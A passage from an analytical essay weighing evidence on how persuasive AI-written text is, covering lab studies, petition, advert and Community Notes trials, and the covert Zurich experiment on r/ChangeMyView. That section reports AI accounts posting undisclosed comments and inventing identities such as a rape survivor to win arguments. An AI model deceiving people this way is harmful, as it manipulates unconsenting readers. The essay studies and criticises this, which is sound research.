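
Researchers pay participants for their attention, so their experiments don't test whether a message can find an audience. Few people would choose to spend 14 minutes debating the state pension age with a stranger. Simon argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. Ordinary chatbot use supports this. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that only about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections, concerned elections or voting.

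Reach also varies far more than skill. In the experiments with debaters, the AI's effect was about 1.6 times that of the elite humans. The tenfold advantage in position from the example of the two street posts would easily outweigh that difference in skill. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) also note that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness in mass persuasion.

Most of these experiments also gave the persuader little competition. In a real campaign, opponents publish replies and people see many messages about the same issue. If both sides use equally persuasive models, their effects may cancel out. Each side would lose support if it stopped, but an observer who saw no change in public opinion might conclude that AI doesn't persuade anyone.

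Visible approval could change how much more persuasive one text is than another. Suppose that, with no signatures displayed, an AI text about closing a street moves readers by 6 points and a council officer's text moves them by 4. If both texts displayed 5,000 signatures, readers might trust the crowd and pay less attention to the arguments, and both texts might move them by 7. The AI text would then be more persuasive in the laboratory but have no advantage on a petition site. Researchers can't detect this in laboratory studies that hide all reactions, but they could by randomly varying both the text and the displayed count.

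Persuasion experiments can measure skill because their conditions are artificial. If researchers let followers, vote counts and ranking vary, a difference between AI and human writers could come from any of them. Similarly, a drug trial in which nurses watch patients take their pills shows what the pills do, though it can't predict how many people will forget to take them at home. Linch calls the persuasion set-ups "quite contrived", but does not go as far as those who conclude that laboratory results are irrelevant to what happens in public.

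This reply is a good answer to the claim that small effects in public disprove AI's persuasive skill, but it doesn't justify multiplying a laboratory effect by the number of people who see a message. Velez and colleagues found that the effect on each person reached was about five times smaller in ordinary use, when a brief aside replaced a full conversation. The effect of a full conversation also varied. One conversation about basic income moved users of the team's own chatbot by 0.36 standard deviations, while in a separate experiment on the survey site Prolific, it moved people by 0.56 with one model and 0.82 with another.

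Laboratory evidence is most useful when the experiment resembles the public case in everything except the crowd and the ranking. For AI-written posts and petitions, the closest match is an experiment in which people read a single text quickly and without much interest. AI most clearly outperformed human experts in long conversations with paid participants, so those results are weaker evidence of how a model's posts compare with a good human writer's.

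## The covert AI experiment on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment and were not paid to read the comments. The researchers posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where users award deltas to comments that change their view. The AI comments won deltas three to six times as often as human ones, but it is much less clear how much of that lead came from the text.

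### From a new post to an AI reply

The researchers, who have remained anonymous, described the experiment in a 2025 extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* Each new post went through six steps:

1. A model with web search discarded the post if answering it required knowledge of anything after 2023, when the training data of the oldest model ended.
2. Software assigned the post at random to one of three conditions, balancing topic and readability across them.
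3. In the personalized condition only, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
4. AI wrote 16 draft replies. In the generic condition it saw only the post, and in the personalized condition it also saw the guesses about the poster. Both conditions used a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The community-aligned condition used a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained further on old comments that had won deltas.
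5. Another model judged the drafts in a knockout tournament.
6. An account run by the team posted the winning draft after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes and never less than ten. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content.

The table shows the share of comments that won a delta and how each condition's rate compares with the personal rates of users who posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. Experts are the users in this group who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year.

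| | Share with a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized AI | 0.18 | 0.13–0.25 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic AI | 0.17 | 0.12–0.23 | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community-aligned AI | 0.09 | 0.05–0.14 | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human comments | 0.03 | 0.02–0.03 | | |

The experiment became a scandal when the forum's moderators revealed it in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). They objected that nobody had consented, that the forum banned undisclosed AI, and that the accounts had posed as people such as a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication. The team dropped the paper only after a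 public backlash and a threat of legal demands from Reddit, which 404 Media reported.

### What the random assignment can show

The researchers randomized posts among the three AI conditions, so comparing any two of them is a proper experiment. Judging by the width of the confidence intervals, each condition had about 160 posts. With so few, the gap of 1.2 percentage points between the personalized and generic conditions has a margin of error of about 8 points. Guessing the poster's age and politics therefore had no detectable benefit, although The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* describes the personalized AI as the most persuasive.

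The community-aligned condition did worse than the other two by 8 to 9 points, which is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.04 against the generic condition). The extra training may have made the comments less persuasive. Comments that won deltas in the past succeeded partly because of luck and timing, so a model that imitates them may learn habits that don't help. But this condition also used only GPT-4o, while the others used three models, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

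The researchers did not randomize posts between AI and human writers. They calculated the human rate from the direct replies that ordinary users chose to write, and counted a reply as successful if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion below it. Each AI comment had been selected over 15 other candidates in a tournament, while a human reply could be a passing thought. Comparing the AI with experts partly addresses this problem, and the generic AI still had a higher rate than 96.5% of experts. However, the researchers don't specify whether individual users' rates cover only direct replies or every comment they made. If the rates cover every comment, an expert who needed four comments to win one delta would score 25%, while an AI account that won one with its only comment would score 100%.

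The experiment also had no group of posts without an AI comment, so it's unclear how many people changed their minds because of the AI. Many posters on this forum give someone a delta anyway. In slides for a 2020 conference talk, *Equitable Persuasion in Incentivized Deliberation*, Manzoor reports that 23.5% of opinions posted between 2013 and 2019 led to at least one delta, with an average of 11 challengers per opinion. An AI comment that makes the most obvious good objection first may receive a delta that would otherwise have gone to a person who made the same objection an hour later. The delta would reflect a real change of mind, but one that would have happened without the AI.

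### The posts that disappeared

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but dropped 583 (55%) because the posts were gone when they collected the results. This matters because posts that disappear probably differ from those that survive. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016), a study of more than 18,000 discussions on the forum, explains that moderators make sure posters give reasons for their views and reply to challengers promptly. Someone who posts an opinion and never comes back may therefore have the post removed, and will not award deltas either.

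In the worst case for the AI, none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta. If deletions affected the three conditions equally, the generic rate would then fall to

> 0.168 × 478 / 1,061 = 0.076,

or about 0.08. The personalized rate would also be about 0.08, and the community-aligned rate 0.04.

Even 0.076 is 2.8 times the human rate of 0.027. The correction may also be too harsh, because the researchers don't explain how they treated deleted posts in the human rate. If they excluded them from that calculation too, the human rate needs a similar correction, and the AI's relative lead stays about the same.

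The Decoder gives totals of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, a rate of 0.077. This does not confirm the worst case, because it measures something different from the 0.168. The 0.168 is the share of surviving posts in one condition on which the AI comment won a delta. The 0.077 is the number of deltas per comment across all conditions, probably including comments that the researchers did not evaluate. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed a public archive of 1,532 of the AI comments, from 1,515 threads in five Reddit communities. That is at least 450 more threads than the 1,061 in the abstract.

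The total of 137 deltas may not be complete either. Jaidka and Ahmed cite public reports of 6 to 12 deltas per account, and the team ran 34 accounts. If each account had at least 6, the total would be at least 204, so either the range or the total must leave out some accounts.

### Early replies

An AI comment that appeared after 15 minutes was often among the first the poster read. Tan and colleagues found that on posts with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. Early challengers also did better among people using the forum for the first time, so experienced users being quicker and better probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

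The Zurich researchers report that their results held when they controlled for the time between a post and its comments, but they give no figures. A rough limit can still be calculated. The generic AI won deltas about six times as often as people did, so if the whole factor of three came from being early, the AI would still be about twice as persuasive. The true correction should be smaller, because the human rate already includes many early comments. Manzoor's estimate of the effect of position is also smaller. Arriving about 24 places later in the queue lowered the chance of a delta by 0.9 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 3.5%.

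Timing alone therefore can't explain the AI's lead, but timing and deleted posts together might explain nearly all of it. Dividing the worst-case ratio of 2.8 by three gives 0.9, which would put the AI level with ordinary users. Both corrections would have to take their most extreme values, which is unlikely, but the published figures do not rule it out.

### The best of sixteen drafts

If the quality of drafts follows a bell curve, the best of 16 is on average about 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical one. The judge model will not always pick the best draft, but even if its scores had a correlation of only 0.3 with the drafts' actual persuasiveness, choosing the highest-scoring draft would give an expected gain of 0.3 × 1.8, or about half a standard deviation.

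The judge chose each comment before any reader had seen it, so the selection could raise the comment's quality but not its luck with the audience. Picking the most successful of many published posts, by contrast, selects for that luck. The gain from the judge's selection is a real part of persuasive skill, and anyone who wants to influence people with AI can easily get it. But it comes from the whole system of models and judge, so a person who asks GPT-4o for one reply to a post should expect a weaker result. Human writers would also do better with 16 drafts and a good editor.

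### Invented lives

The accounts often supported their arguments with false personal histories. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the archived comments and found that 42.9% claimed a social, professional or personal identity, such as being a lawyer, an immigrant or a survivor of abuse. About 65% drew on supposed first-hand experience. The researchers' instructions prohibited lying about facts and real events but permitted the models to make up a persona and past experiences, according to Willison's blog post *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*.

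Willison argues that the experiment may therefore have compared debaters who could invent experiences with debaters who mostly told the truth, rather than AI with humans. People can lie on Reddit too, but probably few claim to be a veteran in one thread and a surrogate mother in the next.

A simple calculation shows how much the inventions would have to achieve to explain everything. Suppose that comments without an invented identity did only as well as human ones, with a delta rate of 0.027, and that 42.9% of the generic comments had one. For the overall rate to reach 0.168, comments with an invented identity would need a rate of

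> (0.168 − 0.571 × 0.027) / 0.429 = 0.36.

If all comments that drew on first-hand experience count as inventions, the required rate is 0.24. Either figure would be extraordinary on a forum where the average reply succeeds about 3% of the time, so false identities probably do not explain the whole lead, though they could explain a good part of it. If an invented identity doubled a comment's chances, the generic comments without one would have had a rate of about 0.12.

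The archive does not record which condition each comment belonged to, so nobody can use it to calculate the real effect for each condition. Comparing comments with and without invented identities would also give an uncertain result, because the use of identities was left to the models. Invented identities may have appeared mainly in comments on personal subjects, where posters might be easier or harder to persuade.

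The comments also differed from human ones in ways unrelated to lying. Three quarters referred to outside sources such as laws or research, while earlier work that Jaidka and Ahmed cite found that most human counter-arguments on the forum make no claim to authority. This fits the laboratory finding that AI persuades by supplying many facts. Tan and colleagues also found that including links was associated with success on the forum.

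### How much a debater's reputation matters

r/ChangeMyView shows the number of deltas users have earned next to their names. This social signal is attached to the writer instead of the text, so even a private reader's judgement may depend on what earlier posters decided. A debater who wins a few deltas by luck may then find it easier to win more.

To measure this effect, researchers have to separate it from skill, since good debaters earn high reputations. Manzoor, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Influence via Ethos*, did so with seven years of discussions from the forum. Manzoor's 2020 talk on an early version of the study sets out the method, which used about a million debates, each between one poster and one challenger. The model was

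> delta (1 or 0) = β₁ × reputation + β₂ × past success rate + β₃ × place in the queue + g(opinion, text) + error.

Reputation is the number of posters the challenger has already persuaded. The researchers use the challenger's past success rate, which is that number divided by the number of earlier debates, as a proxy for skill. The function g, which they estimated with neural networks, adjusts for the opinion under debate and the wording of the reply, so the model compares challengers who answered the same post.

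A factor missing from the model, such as growing rhetorical ability, could still affect both reputation and success. The researchers therefore used the challenger's average place in the queue in past debates as an instrument, a variable that changes reputation but should not otherwise affect whether the current reply succeeds. Suppose two equally good debaters have each answered 100 posts, but one usually arrived third and the other fifteenth. The first will have won more deltas, because posters pay more attention to early replies. If both now answer the same post at the same point in the queue, the first has a higher reputation for reasons unrelated to the quality of the new reply.

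*Influence via Ethos* reports that ten extra reputation points raise the chance of persuading a poster by 31% of the platform average (26% in the talk). The average is 3.5%, so the increase is about 1.1 percentage points. This estimate depends on the instrument being valid, but people who habitually arrive late may also be less committed debaters in ways that the text and past success rate don't capture. Manzoor found that users' success rates did not noticeably improve with experience, which makes growing ability a less likely explanation.

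Reputation can't account for much of the AI's success. An account with 12 deltas would gain about 1.3 percentage points from them, while the generic AI led human commenters by 14 points. The AI accounts also had to build their reputations during the experiment. In Manzoor's data, the average challenger had a reputation of 15.9, although the median was 1, so some of the AI's human rivals had much higher reputations displayed beside their names.

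### Accounts that Reddit removed

Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, a University of Melbourne article, reports that the team disclosed 34 accounts after the experiment and that Reddit had removed 21 of them. According to the experiment's abstract, users never raised the suspicion that AI had written the comments. However, Reddit's chief legal officer stated that the company had caught many of the fake accounts, so they did not all go undetected.

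The removals could have raised or lowered the measured delta rates. If Reddit removed a comment before the poster had read it, even a persuasive one would have counted as a failure. If the researchers excluded comments from removed accounts, the results would cover only the surviving accounts, which may have written more natural or better-liked comments. The abstract mentions dropping deleted posts but does not discuss removed accounts, and the order of events is unclear.

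### One person's delta and a crowd's karma

The abstract also reports, as a sign of engagement, that the accounts collected more than 10,000 points of comment karma, Reddit's running total of up-votes minus down-votes. Karma is much weaker evidence of persuasion than the deltas, though an observer could easily take it as further proof.

A poster who awards a delta has to explain how and why their view changed. The award is one person's decision about one comment, and other readers' votes don't add to it. Karma comes from many readers' votes, so it is open to all the amplification that affects voting on Reddit. The 10,000 points average between five and six for each of the 1,783 comments, but a few popular comments could have earned most of them. The researchers give no comparable figure for human comments, so it isn't clear that the AI comments were unusually popular.

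The votes can come from people the comment did not persuade. Every direct reply on r/ChangeMyView has to challenge the post, so readers who already disagreed with the poster will often upvote a reply that argues their side.

Deltas are not completely independent of the crowd either. Reddit shows comment scores by default, but moderators can hide them. Neither the Zurich researchers nor the moderators report which setting applied during the experiment, so it is unclear whether posters could see how others had voted. Even hidden scores would have some influence, because up-votes also affect the order of replies, as Tan and colleagues note. Another user's reply in support of a comment might sway the poster too. These effects were probably small when the poster read an early comment before many people had voted, but they may have mattered for posters who came back hours later.

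A delta is also an imperfect measure of belief. Posters on this forum volunteer to have their views challenged, so they are probably easier to persuade than most people. They may award a delta for a small concession or out of politeness, and nobody checked whether their new views lasted. Some users questioned whether all the posters were human. These problems affect human and AI comments alike, so they make it harder to apply the rates outside the forum more than they bias the comparison.

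### The 98th percentile and the 78th

In the Forethought article on AI persuasion, Linch compares this experiment with OpenAI's test on posts from the same forum. Linch puts GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's test and the 98th in the Zurich experiment, more than a standard deviation higher, and treats the gap as evidence that typical experiments understate how persuasive the models can be.

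The two percentiles measure different things, however. OpenAI's percentile is the chance that a random AI reply gets a higher rating than a random human reply. Zurich's percentile is the share of users whose delta rate is below the AI's average rate. Delta rates are averages, which vary much less than single replies do, so the same AI can have a far higher percentile on Zurich's measure.

Suppose that the quality of human replies follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that AI replies have the same spread but are better by 1.09 on average. A random AI reply then beats a random human reply 78% of the time. Suppose also that a fifth of the variance in human replies comes from some people being better writers than others, and the rest from variation among each person's own replies. People's personal averages then have a standard deviation of √0.2, or about 0.45. The AI's average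 is 1.09 / 0.45 = 2.4 of these standard deviations above the human mean, which puts it at the 99th percentile of users. The same AI replies therefore put it at the 78th percentile when individual replies are compared and at the 99th when users' averages are compared.

Converting the Zurich result to OpenAI's measure gives an equally misleading contrast. In random pairs of one generic AI comment and one human comment, only the AI comment has a delta 16% of the time, only the human comment does 2% of the time, and 81% are ties. Splitting the ties evenly puts the AI at the 57th percentile. This doesn't mean the AI did worse on the live forum than in OpenAI's test, because most comments get no delta and a yes-or-no outcome hides any differences between them. But the two original percentiles, 98 and 78, are calculated differently, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless.

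The tests also used different AI systems and human comparison groups. The Zurich conditions that reached the 98th and 99th percentiles used three models, although Linch describes the experiment as a test of GPT-4o. Only the community-aligned condition, at the 89th percentile, used GPT-4o alone, and that version had extra training. OpenAI compared its models with human replies that had been persuasive, whereas the Zurich experiment compared its AI with active users in general. Choosing the best of 16 drafts and inventing identities may have raised the Zurich result further.

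Laboratory tests may still understate how persuasive the models are. These percentiles don't show that, but Linch has a better argument that doesn't depend on them. Researchers who follow ethical rules usually don't let a model claim to be a rape survivor, while people who use AI to manipulate others have no such scruples. Linch therefore considers the experiment more realistic because it was unfair, and finds the ease with which the models lied more informative than their exact percentile. To learn how much those lies add to a model's persuasive skill, the Zurich team would have needed a fourth condition in which the AI had to tell the truth about itself.

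## Tests of AI writing tools and AI adverts on live platforms

The Zurich researchers could randomize their own comments but had no control over the human comments they used for comparison. Companies that run platforms have more control because they can give an AI writing tool to some users and withhold it from others. Comparing the two groups shows how the tool changes results in public, but those results still depend on who sees the text, so they don't measure persuasive skill directly.

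### A writing tool that reached Australia late

In 2023, Change.org added a tool that uses an OpenAI language model to draft a petition from a short description of the cause. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access from the start of October. Change.org delayed full access in Australia until late December, for internal reasons unrelated to research. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) used the eleven weeks in between as a natural experiment in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. They collected 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024 and based their main estimates on 279,131 of them, all in English and from these four countries.

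Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how two groups change over time:

> effect = (after − before, in countries with the tool) − (after − before, in Australia).

Suppose that the share of petitions with a comment falls from 40% to 36% in the countries with the tool, and from 38% to 36% in Australia. The estimated effect of the tool is a fall of 2 percentage points, because Australia's share fell by 2 points without the tool and the other countries' share would probably have fallen by about as much anyway. A before-and-after comparison of only the countries with the tool would put the effect at a 4-point fall, and a comparison of all the countries only after the launch would show no effect.

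This reasoning assumes that the shares would have moved in parallel if nobody had received the tool. Nobody can check that directly, but Corpus and colleagues found no significant difference in trends over the 65 weeks before Change.org began testing the tool. They also repeated the analysis with a false launch date a year earlier and found no effect. The main estimate still relies heavily on one country, so anything else that changed petitions in Australia during those eleven weeks would look like an effect of the tool. A separate analysis that also used New Zealand and India for comparison gave similar results.

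### More persuasive petitions, no more support

The tool lengthened the median petition by 54 words, or about half, and raised its reading level by one and a half school grades. It also made petitions more alike, and verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became much more common in their titles.

Independent raters found the newer petitions more persuasive. Fourteen graduate students scored 417 petitions, about half from before the tool was introduced and half from after, with three ratings for each petition. The average persuasiveness score rose from 2.46 to 3.12, a difference of 0.86 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider large. If the scores follow bell curves, a random petition from the later period would score higher than a random earlier one about 73% of the time.

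Yet petitions did not gain more support. The main outcome was the share that received a comment within 30 days from someone other than the author. People comment only on petitions they have signed, so a comment indicates fairly strong support. Access to the tool changed this share by −2.51 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.36 to 1.34. The fall could be due to chance, but an increase of more than about 1.3 points is unlikely. The share of petitions that reached ten signatures fell significantly in the main analysis. This fall was not significant when the researchers adjusted for other changes in petitions and their writers, or when they calculated the uncertainty by country.

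The raters' scores and the public results come from different comparisons. The improvement in scores was measured by comparing earlier petitions with later ones, without an Australian control group, so part of it may be due to ChatGPT and similar tools, which people were also starting to use. Like OpenAI's evaluators, the raters judged how persuasive a text seemed, not whether it changed their own minds.

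The public results, meanwhile, show the effect of having access to the tool, not of using it. Corpus and colleagues built a classifier to estimate how many people used it. In the last of the eleven weeks, it labelled 67.9% of petitions in the countries with the tool as AI-generated, compared with 27.7% in Australia, where people could still use other AI tools. Access therefore seems to have raised the share of AI-generated petitions by about 40 points. If it affected support only through those extra AI petitions, the effect on each of them would be

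> −2.51 / 0.40 ≈ −6 percentage points,

with an interval from about −16 to +3. So the tool might have raised a petition's chance of getting a comment by about three points, or slightly more if fewer people used it in the earlier weeks.

The tool could also help individual writers without raising the average. Everyone in a country got access at the same time, and if people have time to support only a few petitions, better writing by everyone may not change the total number of signatures and comments. Corpus and colleagues note that they did not measure the benefit to individual users.

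They did, however, follow 4,611 people who wrote more than one petition. Among those who wrote their first without the tool and their second with access to it, 40.5% of first petitions received a comment, compared with 35.7% of second petitions. This fall was statistically significant, while a smaller fall among people who never had access was not. The researchers conclude that access is associated with significantly worse outcomes for repeat writers.

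That conclusion is too strong. A significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in another do not show that the two falls differ. The paper's model estimates the difference between them at −0.09 in log odds, with a standard error of 0.12, so it could easily be chance. The largest fall was among people who had access both times. The results for repeat writers therefore give no sign that the tool helped, but they don't show that it did harm.

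### Three explanations for the lack of improvement

The number of people writing petitions stayed close to what earlier data predicted, so an influx of less able writers probably didn't hide an improvement. Corpus and colleagues suggest three other explanations, each of which implies something different about the AI's persuasive skill.

AI may have improved the language of petitions without improving their substance. A petition often depends on local knowledge that the model lacks and a hurried user doesn't supply, and petition titles did become slightly less concrete after the tool arrived. The student raters didn't know the communities involved, so they may have found a petition about closing a street persuasive when the people who live there would have found the same petition empty.

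Readers may also have suspected that AI wrote the petitions and trusted them less. This too would be a weakness in persuasive skill, because the text itself would put people off even if they could not see how many others had signed. The researchers doubt that suspicion explains much, since Change.org gave readers no indication at the time that a petition might be AI-written, though some readers could still have recognised the style.

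The third explanation is that people who put less work into a petition feel less attached to it and promote it less. This could matter a lot, because petitions depend on people sharing them on social networks and sending them to friends. If writers promote a petition less, fewer people see it, so it can get fewer signatures even if its text is more persuasive. Suppose a resident sends her own petition to 130 people and 10% sign, which gives her 13 signatures. If an AI draft would persuade 12% but she sends it to only 100 people, she gets 12.

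One finding fits this explanation well. Before the tool arrived, petitions that the raters considered well written and persuasive were more likely to attract support. Afterwards, this relationship weakened, and the relationship between writing quality and comments slightly reversed. Good writing may once have been a sign of a committed campaigner who would also work hard to spread the petition. With the tool, less committed people could produce good writing too. But the finding rests on only 417 petitions, and would also fit the second explanation if readers had begun to associate polished writing with AI.

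Promotion is especially important here because the study measured whether petitions reached low signature thresholds. Corpus and colleagues chose these because most petitions attract little support, and because raw counts would favour issues that affect many people over neighbourhood ones. They did not expect Change.org's homepage to affect whether petitions reached the thresholds, since it features only petitions that have already won or have at least hundreds of signatures. Van de Rijt's experiment on the same site also found that seeing extra signatures had very little effect. However, a petition's first ten signatures may come mostly from the author's friends and relatives, who might sign almost anything the author wrote. In that case, reaching ten depends more on how many of them the author contacts than on how well the text persuades strangers. The results were similar with other thresholds,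 but promotion matters for those too.

Data on how many people opened each petition would help separate these explanations. If the tool reduced promotion, fewer people would open the petitions, but the proportion of visitors who signed would not fall, whereas it would fall if the texts were less convincing. Corpus and colleagues had only public data, which don't include visits. They also tested a tool from 2023, and language models have improved greatly since then.

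### Advert text trained on clicks

Advertising platforms do record how many people see a text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that current and former employees of Meta, Facebook's owner, trained to write adverts that people click on. The model became part of a Facebook tool that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text, which the advertiser can use, edit or ignore.

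The team started with old adverts that companies had run with several human-written texts but the same image, title and targeting settings. They trained one model to predict which of two texts had the higher click rate. They then used its predictions as a reward to train a second model, AdLlama, to write new versions.

In a ten-week trial in early 2024, 34,849 American advertisers were randomly given either the AI model AdLlama or an earlier model trained to imitate selected examples of advert text. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate, at about 3.3% of views instead of 3.1% (p = 0.03). The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the gain could be very small or fairly large.

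This is good evidence that training a model on clicks can help advertisers get more clicks. Both groups had an AI tool, so the comparison doesn't show whether AI writes better adverts than people do. It also isn't evidence about belief, because clicks and attitudes can move in opposite directions. In Donati and Song's experiments, hostile comments under a post brought more clicks but made attitudes less favourable.

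Even the gain in clicks may not come entirely from better writing. Jiang and colleagues randomized advertisers, not the people who saw the adverts, so their estimate includes the effects of everything advertisers and Facebook did differently with AdLlama's texts. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions of their adverts, and Facebook's system favours the versions that perform best. With more versions to choose from, the system could have found better ones even if AdLlama's average text was no better. The adverts did not get more views in total, but Facebook may have shown them to different people.

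### When the better advert gets the worse audience

Advertisers often compare two adverts with an A/B test, which platforms such as Facebook offer as a standard tool. The platform randomly divides users into those who may see advert A and those who may see advert B. Most users in each group never see their advert, and an algorithm chooses the ones who do, partly by predicting who will respond to that advert. The two adverts can therefore reach different kinds of people despite the random split, a problem known as divergent delivery. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) shows that this can make the weaker advert appear stronger.

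Suppose that a campaign tests two adverts for closing a street to cars, one by an AI and one by a council officer. The officer's advert is better with both cyclists and drivers. But the AI advert mentions bicycles in its first line, so the algorithm shows it mostly to cyclists:

| | Cyclists who click | Drivers who click | Cyclists in the audience | Overall click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advert | 10% | 2% | 80% | 8.4% |
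| Officer's advert | 12% | 3% | 30% | 5.7% |

The AI advert's overall rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%, and the officer's is 0.3 × 12% + 0.7 × 3% = 5.7%. But if both audiences had been half cyclists and half drivers, the officer's advert would have had the higher rate, at 7.5% against 6%.

The campaign would probably not notice the problem, because platforms report results by broad categories such as age and gender, while their algorithms use far more information. Braun and Schwartz explain that such a reversal is more likely when the adverts differ little in quality and the groups of users differ a lot in how readily they respond. AI and human adverts may often differ little in quality, since a competent person and a good model can both write a decent advert.

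Braun and Schwartz came across the problem when they tested 14 adverts on Facebook in 2018, most of them for jobs with the City of Detroit. All the adverts had the same target audience, but women made up 52.2% of the people who saw adverts for a domestic violence unit and 47.4% of those who saw adverts for patrol officers. The algorithm that produced this five-point gap had probably also created differences that Facebook didn't report. Statistical weighting could correct the reported gap, which might not matter much by itself, but nobody outside the company could correct the unreported differences.

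*Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* (Eckles, Gordon and Johnson, 2018) had already raised the same objection to a study of adverts designed to suit people's psychological traits. If Facebook's algorithm learns from early responses which users to show each advert to, a matching advert may do better partly because its audience is more responsive. *Reply to Eckles et al*, by the original researchers, accepted that such algorithms could threaten the validity of field studies but considered them unlikely to explain the study's results. The objection also applies to A/B tests used to show that AI-personalized adverts persuade better.

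Divergent delivery is common. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) examined 181,890 A/B tests on Meta's platforms. They compared the audiences of the adverts in each test on 86 characteristics, including 72 numbers that Meta's system uses to choose which adverts people see. In 22% of these comparisons, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference.

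Most of these researchers work for Meta. They argue that divergent delivery is an intended feature, because an advertiser who plans to run the winning advert on Facebook wants to know how it will do with the audience Facebook will find for it. That is a fair point about advertising, but the result still doesn't measure persuasive skill.

Burtch and colleagues disagree with Braun and Schwartz about whether advertisers can prevent the two adverts in a test from reaching different audiences. They found no sign of different audiences in tests where both adverts had identical settings for goals, targeting, budget, bidding and placement. But only three of the 181,890 tests met their strictest criteria. They found 17 more over a longer period and ran one themselves, with the same result. They recommend identical settings but don't claim that this always prevents the problem. An A/B test with ordinary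 settings is therefore weak evidence that an AI text is better, though a test with the recommended settings is more convincing.

Burtch and colleagues found practically no imbalance in 3,204 tests of another kind, which compare an advert with no advert. In these tests, the algorithm first selects people for the advert, and the platform then withholds it from a random group of them. This gives a sound estimate of the advert's effect on the people it reaches. But running one such test for an AI advert and another for a human advert doesn't give a fair comparison of the two, because each estimate applies to a different audience.

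### AI-written notes on X

Platform rules can also make AI text look worse than it is. On the social network X, volunteers write Community Notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. X displays a note publicly if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. X also lets AI systems write notes and labels them as AI-written.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI note writer from November 2025 to January 2026. It used one model to search for evidence and another, GPT-5-mini, to write the notes. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote about the same set of posts.

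X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones, but the AI notes had less time to collect ratings. X let AI systems write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note at any time. On posts that had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI one. AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and X's scoring formula holds down the scores of notes with few ratings.

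The gap disappeared when Li and Bakker compared notes that appeared within 30 minutes of each other on the same post. X displayed 21.6% of those AI notes and 20.7% of the human ones. This suggests that the AI's lower success rate was largely due to timing, but there were only about a hundred notes of each kind, too few to show that they were equally good.

Li and Bakker conclude that the AI notes were actually better. In their main analysis, politically moderate raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was smaller among raters with stronger political leanings. It also looks smaller when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. In 71% of those comparisons, the person gave both notes the same rating, and in 54% of the rest, the person rated the AI note higher.

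Comparisons of X's own scores for the notes are even less clear. The AI note scored higher in 52.3% of pairs, but in only 46.4% when every post counted equally, and either figure could be consistent with no difference. Overall, the evidence suggests that the AI notes were about as good as the human ones and perhaps slightly better.

Raters more often said that the AI notes cited good sources (58% of the time, compared with 51% for human notes). This is similar to the laboratory finding that AI persuades by supplying facts. Raters also more often called the AI notes unnecessary, sometimes because the AI had tried to correct a joke. The AI label evidently didn't prevent good ratings. This is some evidence that readers don't always penalize AI writing, although they may judge a factual note differently from a personal appeal.

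Li and Bakker do not say whether raters could see earlier ratings, so herding may have affected the results. Even if X hid individual ratings, anyone who rated a note after X displayed it publicly could infer that earlier raters had approved of it. Raters may also have learned from another note they had already read on the same post. Both effects could have favoured the human notes, which usually came earlier. But an earlier human note could also have helped an AI note by convincing raters that the post was misleading.

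Raters judge whether a note would be useful to readers, and they may already know that the post is wrong, so a helpful rating also does not measure persuasion.

AI systems can also have a large effect on Community Notes without writing better notes than people do. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers supported 86% growth in the number of notes that X displays. Most of the AI notes that raters found helpful enough to display were on posts for which nobody else had proposed one. Much of the AI's success therefore comes from covering posts that people had left without a note, which would raise the number of displayed notes even if every AI note were only as good as a typical human one.

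## Records of deployed AI content: views, shares, influence operations and elections

Most AI-written content is never tested in an experiment. People publish it once, to whatever audience they have, and outsiders see only the views, shares or votes that follow. These records cover far more content than experiments do, but AI posts may differ from human ones in who publishes them, when, and with how much funding.

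### Predicting spread before a post goes out

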